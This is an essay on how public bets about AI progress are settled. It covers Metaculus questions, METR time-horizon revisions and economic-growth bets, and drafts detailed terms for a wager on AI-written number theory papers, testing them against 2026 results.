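Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, which depends on four named tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had passed three of them and only a classic Atari game remained. GPT-4.5 had passed a test equivalent to the Loebner Prize, GPT-3 had met the standard on the Winograd Schema Challenge, and GPT-4 had met the standard on the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

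The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, was last held in 2019, years before GPT-4.5 existed. If a question names a contest that has closed, the resolver can wait for it to return, which in practice means resolving NO, or accept another test as equivalent. Mollick accepted another test, but a trader who bet on NO might disagree.

The Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, became too easy for AI models, so developers have little reason to run it on new systems. This matters because Mollick's three passes came from three different models. If one system has to pass every test, somebody must run the old tests on it. The remaining Atari game may be unsolved because it is hard, or because nobody with a strong model has seriously tried to solve it.

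A private bet that relies on such a question also inherits its defects. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that general AI will arrive within five years, and uses a Metaculus question to settle the bet. The result could change if Metaculus rewords the question, shuts down, or recognises the event a year late, even though the bettors agreed to none of this.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly had to rebuild its test of a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved.

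When METR changed its set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks were better but acknowledged that they measured something slightly different. The winner of a bet on whether the doubling time was below 100 days would have depended on which set of tasks the bet used.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year and about 100,000-fold in five. A threshold that matched the trend five years ahead would require tasks that take a person about 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 years of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but nobody could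 build such a test in advance. Bettors who choose a threshold they can test today therefore risk seeing AI pass it years early.

Passing a time-horizon threshold may also mean less than the bettors expected. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in the November report that required judgment. In one, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A bet on time horizons would mostly reward progress on tasks with checkable answers, even if the bettors had been arguing about AI's judgment.

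New versions of a test also make old forecasts hard to score. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the forecaster already thought the guess was too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours, but METR used harder tasks, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether the forecast was good.

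### Bets on the economy

Economic statistics avoid some of these problems because output has no maximum. In August 2026, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would cause explosive growth in the United States (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The break-even probability is therefore 20%. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real output per person is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier.

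The comparison with the previous peak is the most important clause because, without it, a rebound after a recession could win the bet. If output per person fell by 14% in a recession and then recovered completely within a year, it would have grown by 16% without the country becoming richer than it was before the recession.

The other terms name a single official data series and exclude AI systems from the population, in case statisticians start counting them. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the government's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions do not affect the result. The main weakness is that the bettors have not yet chosen the arbiter who would settle the bet if the government abandoned the series.

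Fixed economic thresholds can still go out of date. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* used revenue figures for AI companies. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had grown so quickly that the criteria for a crash could probably no longer be met. Loosely defined categories are also a risk. Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that the economy would stay normal until February 2029. DeBoer would win only if every condition on a list held, including that no "occupational category" would lose half its jobs. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, warned that deBoer could lose the whole bet if a tiny category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

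### How the bets compare

| Bet | Is the winner clear? | Has the losing side accepted it? | Does it measure the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil | Not yet, and the rules omit how many trials to pass | Still open | Partly, since imitation is only one sign of intelligence |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Not formally when they conceded | Yes, years early | Poorly, since two easy benchmarks were enough |
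| Caplan and Barnett | Not formally, though Caplan expects to lose | He accepts the evidence but has not conceded | Poorly, since exams reveal little about economic effects |
| Marcus and Brundage | Not yet, and it will depend on a panel | Still open | Fairly well, since both agreed that eight tasks would be strong evidence of general AI |
| US growth | Should be, from official data | Still open | Closely, since they disagreed about growth |

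A bet can have an objective test and still fail to measure the disagreement behind it. Barnett and Besiroglu could look up most of their scores, but had not checked what the scores meant. Marcus and Brundage chose tasks much closer to what they were arguing about, but gave a panel wide discretion. The growth bet does well on both precision and relevance because the disagreement was already about a number that a government publishes. Mathematics has no such number, so a bet on it has to give up some of one or the other.

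These bets are also a selected sample. People bet when they disagree strongly, find someone to take the other side and don't mind losing in public. Many offers get no takers. Marcus has twice offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet on Musk's AI predictions and received no reply. Barnett was surprised that so few people accepted the 2022 offer, given how poor its terms were for him and Besiroglu.

The bets that people remember may be unusual too. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) mentions winning a bet on autonomous vehicles that he made with Ryan Avent in 2010. It ran for 16 years, and the two discussed the result on Lee's podcast. The terms of other bets that old may have been forgotten. According to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), Caplan had made more than 20 public bets by March 2024 and lost none. This shows that he chose his bets well,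 but not that people who bet against dramatic change usually win.

Forecasts are a better guide than bets to which side tends to be wrong, because many people can answer the same question without having to find an opponent. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

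## A full set of terms, tested on the results of 2026

No official statistic can settle a bet on research mathematics, so its terms have to be longer than those of a bet on economic growth. Suppose a believer and a sceptic disagree about whether AI can repeatedly write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals*, at about the cost of a top mathematician's paper. They sign the terms below on January 1, 2026. The believer stakes $25,000 and the sceptic $75,000, so the break-even probability is 25%.

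1. System: Any AI system counts, including a team of models with custom software, if the public can use it within six months of the paper's release or the developer lets an outsider run it on a new problem. Outsiders can then test whether the ability is real.
2. Field: The main theorem must answer a question in number theory, whatever methods the proof uses. Naming a field stops a developer from choosing whichever area is easiest for AI.
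3. Problem selection: Anyone may choose the problems, but the developer must list every number theory problem the system attempted in the 12 months before its last qualifying paper. Without the list, a lucky system looks the same as a strong one.
4. Human help: People may state the problem, send messages with no mathematical content, and edit the wording and references of the finished paper. They may not suggest a method, point out a mistake or choose which approach the system should continue, because any of these could be the hardest part of the work.
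5. Novelty: A specialist and an AI system with internet access each search for an earlier proof, and anyone else has 60 days from the paper's release to report one. Two searches are worth the trouble because AI systems have often rediscovered published results.
6. Correctness: Either a Lean proof passes Lean's kernel and one independent checker, and an expert confirms that it states the paper's main theorem, or two specialists confirm in writing that they have checked the written proof. The second option allows for subjects that Lean's library barely covers.
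7. Quality: Three number theorists with no ties to an AI developer say, without conferring, whether they would have recommended the paper to the *Annals* in 2025 if a human had submitted it. They ignore any results that appeared after the paper, and two yes votes are enough, so that one person's taste cannot decide the bet.
8. Cost: The resolver adds up the inference cost of every run on the problems listed under clause 3, at list prices on the day, and divides by the number of qualifying papers. The average may not exceed $100,000 in nominal dollars. A model with no list price takes the price of its developer's most expensive public model. Failures count because a mathematician's salary covers failures too.
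9. Number of successes: Three papers from one system must qualify, none of them relying on another, and a single great theorem is not enough. One success is too easy to get by luck.
10. Deadline: The papers must be public by 23:59 UTC on March 1, 2030, with a dated copy in an archive that no AI developer controls. The resolver rules within a year of that date, which gives the judges time to read.
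11. Evidence: For each paper, the developer publishes the model's name, the prompts, the logs of all runs, their cost and the number of failures. A paper with something missing stays undecided, and does not count if the gap remains when the resolver rules, so the sceptic never has to take a company's word.
12. Resolver: A named mathematician with no stake applies the terms, and two named substitutes stand by, since one person may well become unavailable in five years.
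13. Amendments: Both bettors must sign any change. The resolver may explain an unclear term, and should do so before anyone knows whom the explanation will help.
14. Cancellation: Both sides get their stakes back if the resolver and a substitute agree that nobody can apply the terms, or if the winning papers appear within 60 days of signing. The second condition protects against a bettor who already knew about them.
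15. Payment: The stakes earn interest in a joint account, and the winner receives everything, less the judges' fees, within 30 days of the ruling. Either side may concede earlier, because nobody gains from waiting once both agree.

The figure of three papers in clause 9 comes from the following calculation. Suppose each run costs $50,000 and succeeds 20% of the time, so a paper costs $250,000 on average. The system still has a 36% chance of producing a paper within two runs, for no more than $100,000. It has only about a 10% chance of producing three papers within six runs, for no more than $300,000.

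Mathematicians have asked companies for much of the information that clause 11 requires. AGMAI, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. It recommended that companies publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of each result. It also wants them to say how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* likewise warns that announcing results in press releases or blog posts without the necessary information endangers proper evaluation. The bet also needs the logs of abandoned runs and the cost of the failures.

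### Four papers under these terms

The table applies the first eleven clauses to three real results and an invented one. The real results are OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis from OpenAI's October release. In the invented case, a public model writes a good number theory paper in a run costing $90,000, after forty failed runs on other problems. Nobody helped the model, and the developer has published everything. No panel has voted on the real papers, so the table's entries for their novelty and quality are predictions.

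| Clause | Unit distance | Riemann hypothesis | Quasi-Riemann | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System | Undecided unless OpenAI says which public model it became | Passes if the public can use that version of Claude by May 20, 2027 | Passes if the model is public by April 6, 2027 | Passes |
| 2. Field | Fails, as the question is geometric | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Problem selection | Undecided, no list of attempts | Undecided, no list of attempts | Undecided, as a total is not a list | Passes |
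| 4. Human help | Passes, by the nine mathematicians' account | Fails, as Alpöge set the direction | Undecided | Passes |
| 5. Novelty | Probably passes | Open until January 19, 2027 | Probably passes | Passes |
| 6. Correctness | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 7. Quality | Probably passes | Fails until there is a paper to judge | Probably passes | Passes, two votes to one |
| 8. Cost | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on the failures |
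| 9. Number | One of three at most | One of three at most | One of three at most | One of three at most |
| 10. Deadline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 11. Evidence | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Passes |

The last four clauses concern the bettors. They would not have stopped the bet, because none of the real results appeared within 60 days of signing.

The only term the unit distance paper definitely fails is the one that specifies the field. If the bettors had written "mathematics" instead of "number theory", the paper could have counted as one of the three once OpenAI disclosed the missing facts.

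The Riemann proof is the greatest of these results, but it doesn't count for the believer because Alpöge helped. The panel also has nothing to read. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. That is 125 years of the *Annals*, if the journal publishes 40 papers a year of 50 pages each (the length is a guess). Grey Enlightenment (2026) points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* that the cost is also undisclosed. If Claude's unsuccessful attempt in August used the same system, clause 8 would add its cost to the total.

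Torres also reports that Alpöge said the timing of the announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which Alpöge had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. If a bet's deadline had fallen that week, the winner could have depended on a company's schedule.

The quasi-Riemann paper comes closest to qualifying. It proves, in 199 pages, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues found that the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the theorem in the paper. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari calling the result "a very strong intermediate result". The Riemann proof made it obsolete six weeks later, which is why the judges must ignore later work under clause 7.

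What people contributed to that paper is much less clear. OpenAI has said that the quasi-Riemann result did not come from its standard procedure, so its general statements about its results are not much use here. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported the company's statement that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the 372 results.

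A believer could look for the other two papers in the same release. One candidate is about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always determine whether an equation has a solution in fractions. But its proof relies on two other new results from the release, so under clause 9 the believer could not count all three papers. The believer would also need to know how many of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI attempted were in number theory, and what those runs cost.

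For the invented paper, the result depends on what the forty failures cost and whether they count. Suppose the same system later writes two more qualifying papers for $90,000 each, with no further failures. The three successful runs cost $270,000, so the failures can cost at most $30,000 in total, or $750 each, if the average is to stay within $100,000 per paper. If each failure cost $5,000, the average would be about $157,000 and the believer would lose. If all forty failed problems were in combinatorics, clause 3 would exclude them and the average would be $90,000. The sceptic should therefore check how the developer classified the problems it failed to solve.

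### What strict terms cost

Under these terms, the believer would still not have won by December 2026, four months after Litt conceded a similar bet. Some of this delay is intended, because the claim is about repeated, unaided work. But much of it comes from missing information, and AI may already have the ability the bet is about.

A believer should allow for this when agreeing the odds. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will write the three papers, but sees an even chance that a developer will then publish everything clause 11 requires, should put the chance of winning at 40%. That person should accept the 3 to 1 odds here but refuse an even bet. The bettors could relax the clause and accept a sworn statement from the developer instead of full logs. The believer would then win sooner, but the sceptic would have to trust the company on the point that outsiders find hardest to check.

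The panel is expensive too. If three judges each spend ten hours on each of three papers at $100 an hour, the panel costs $9,000. Taking that from the winnings raises the believer's break-even probability from 25% to about 27.5%. Litt and Besiroglu staked $1,000 between them, so the same panel would have cost nine times the pot.

### Five clauses for a small bet

Two friends betting $100 each can manage with much less:

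1. By December 31, 2028, somebody publishes a number theory paper whose proof an AI found.
2. People may choose the problem and edit the paper, but nobody may tell the AI how to prove the theorem.
3. A mathematician whom both friends trust believes that the paper is correct and new, and would have recommended it to the *Annals* in 2025.
4. The successful run cost no more than $100,000. If nobody has published a figure, the mathematician makes a best guess.
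5. The loser pays within a week of the mathematician's answer. If there is no answer by June 30, 2029, nobody pays.

The mathematician does not have to check every line, because other people will probably check some of them. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems with it within hours. A month without serious objections to a paper that people are reading would be enough to settle a $100 bet.

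Under the short terms, the invented paper wins the bet at once, whatever the forty failures cost. The sceptic may feel cheated, especially if the system never writes another good paper. The Riemann proof still doesn't qualify, because Alpöge told Claude which ideas to combine. For the quasi-Riemann paper, the mathematician would have to decide whether to believe what OpenAI says about human help, and then guess the cost. The friends could also quarrel if an earlier proof turned up after the loser had paid. They should probably agree that the payment is final, and accept that the bet shows only that AI has written one good paper.

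### Trying the terms on imagined outcomes

The bettors can find many of these disputes before they put any money down. Each writes ten imagined outcomes, and they combine the lists. Each then decides who would win in every case and notes the clause that settles it. They should not see each other's answers until both have finished, because people easily persuade themselves they agree with an answer they have already read. The resolver should do the exercise too, because a resolver who reads a clause differently from both bettors is a serious problem.

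They then rewrite every clause that produced different answers. An invented believer and sceptic might disagree about the full terms like this:

| Imagined outcome | Believer | Sceptic | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader tells the AI that Lemma 4 is hard to follow, and the revised version also closes a gap | Counts | Does not count | Comments on wording may reach the AI only after the developer has published a digital fingerprint of the proof, and the argument may not change afterwards |
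| Two papers come from one model and the third from its successor | Counts | Does not count | All models from one developer are one system |
| One judge votes yes, one votes no and one declines to vote | Undecided | Does not count | A substitute replaces a judge who declines |
| A half-page paper refutes a famous conjecture with one example | The judges decide | Does not count | A paper may be of any length |

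The bettors should then try a fresh set of outcomes, because the new wording was designed to fit the old ones. If they would disagree about 10% of all possible outcomes, a set of twenty has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of revealing at least one disagreement. Agreement on all twenty is reassuring, but the bettors could still disagree on up to about 14% of outcomes (at 95% confidence). These figures assume that the imagined outcomes resemble the real ones, which they may not, since few people in January 2026 would have listed a 17-million-line proof with no paper.

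The exercise would probably have helped Litt and Besiroglu. One obvious outcome to imagine is that an AI writes one excellent number theory paper and never manages another. Considering it would have raised the question of repeatability before the bet began. Instead, a trader raised it two months later. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet on cultured meat that Dickens and Shlegeris needed an arbiter to interpret. They could have asked themselves beforehand whether a food truck was a restaurant.

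Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* includes a one-sided version of this exercise, in which its creator answers a list of hypothetical questions. If an AI solved a famous open problem but often failed on problems that people can do, the creator would ask whether a human with the same abilities would be the greatest mathematician of all time. One trader replied that an AI could write 300 *Annals* papers by finding counterexamples and might be the greatest "by some metrics", but that resolving the question YES for that would be stupid. The creator had considered this kind of AI and still missed the objection, so it is better for both sides to do the exercise.

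### What forecasting platforms recommend

Metaculus's advice to question writers supports most of the full terms. It tells them to define their terms, settle borderline cases in advance and name a fallback in case a source disappears. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question is open and does not let authors resolve their own questions, so Litt could not have been the judge there. Its checklist for approving questions requires absolute dates and generally recommends inflation-adjusted sums for questions that run ten years or more, so a nominal cap is reasonable for a four-year bet.

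But Metaculus would probably reject the full terms. It turns down questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough, and the quality panel alone would need about 90 hours. That limit makes sense for a website with thousands of questions, but it also pushes question writers towards things that are easy to look up, such as test scores. Two private bettors with $100,000 at stake can justify taking longer.

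The checklist also advises against questions that depend on a person saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well defined. Its example is when the losing candidate in a US presidential election will concede. Someone under pressure may choose vague words, and people then argue about whether they count. Litt's concession, which came before the terms had been met, shows the danger. A judge's yes or no to a fixed question is much less open to interpretation, so clause 7 probably falls under the exception.

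Metaculus also assumes by default that a question is about the true answer and that a named source is only a way to find it. The full terms instead make two yes votes on quality final, even if most number theorists later think the judges were wrong. Waiting for the whole field to form an opinion could take decades.

A contributor to *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* argues that some ambiguity is inevitable and that, where it arises, the intention behind the question should guide its resolution, especially when experts decide the outcome. Bettors can follow this advice by stating what they disagree about in one sentence above the clauses. The resolver should use that sentence only where the clauses give no answer. Otherwise, a bettor who had lost under the terms could dispute the result by appealing to it.
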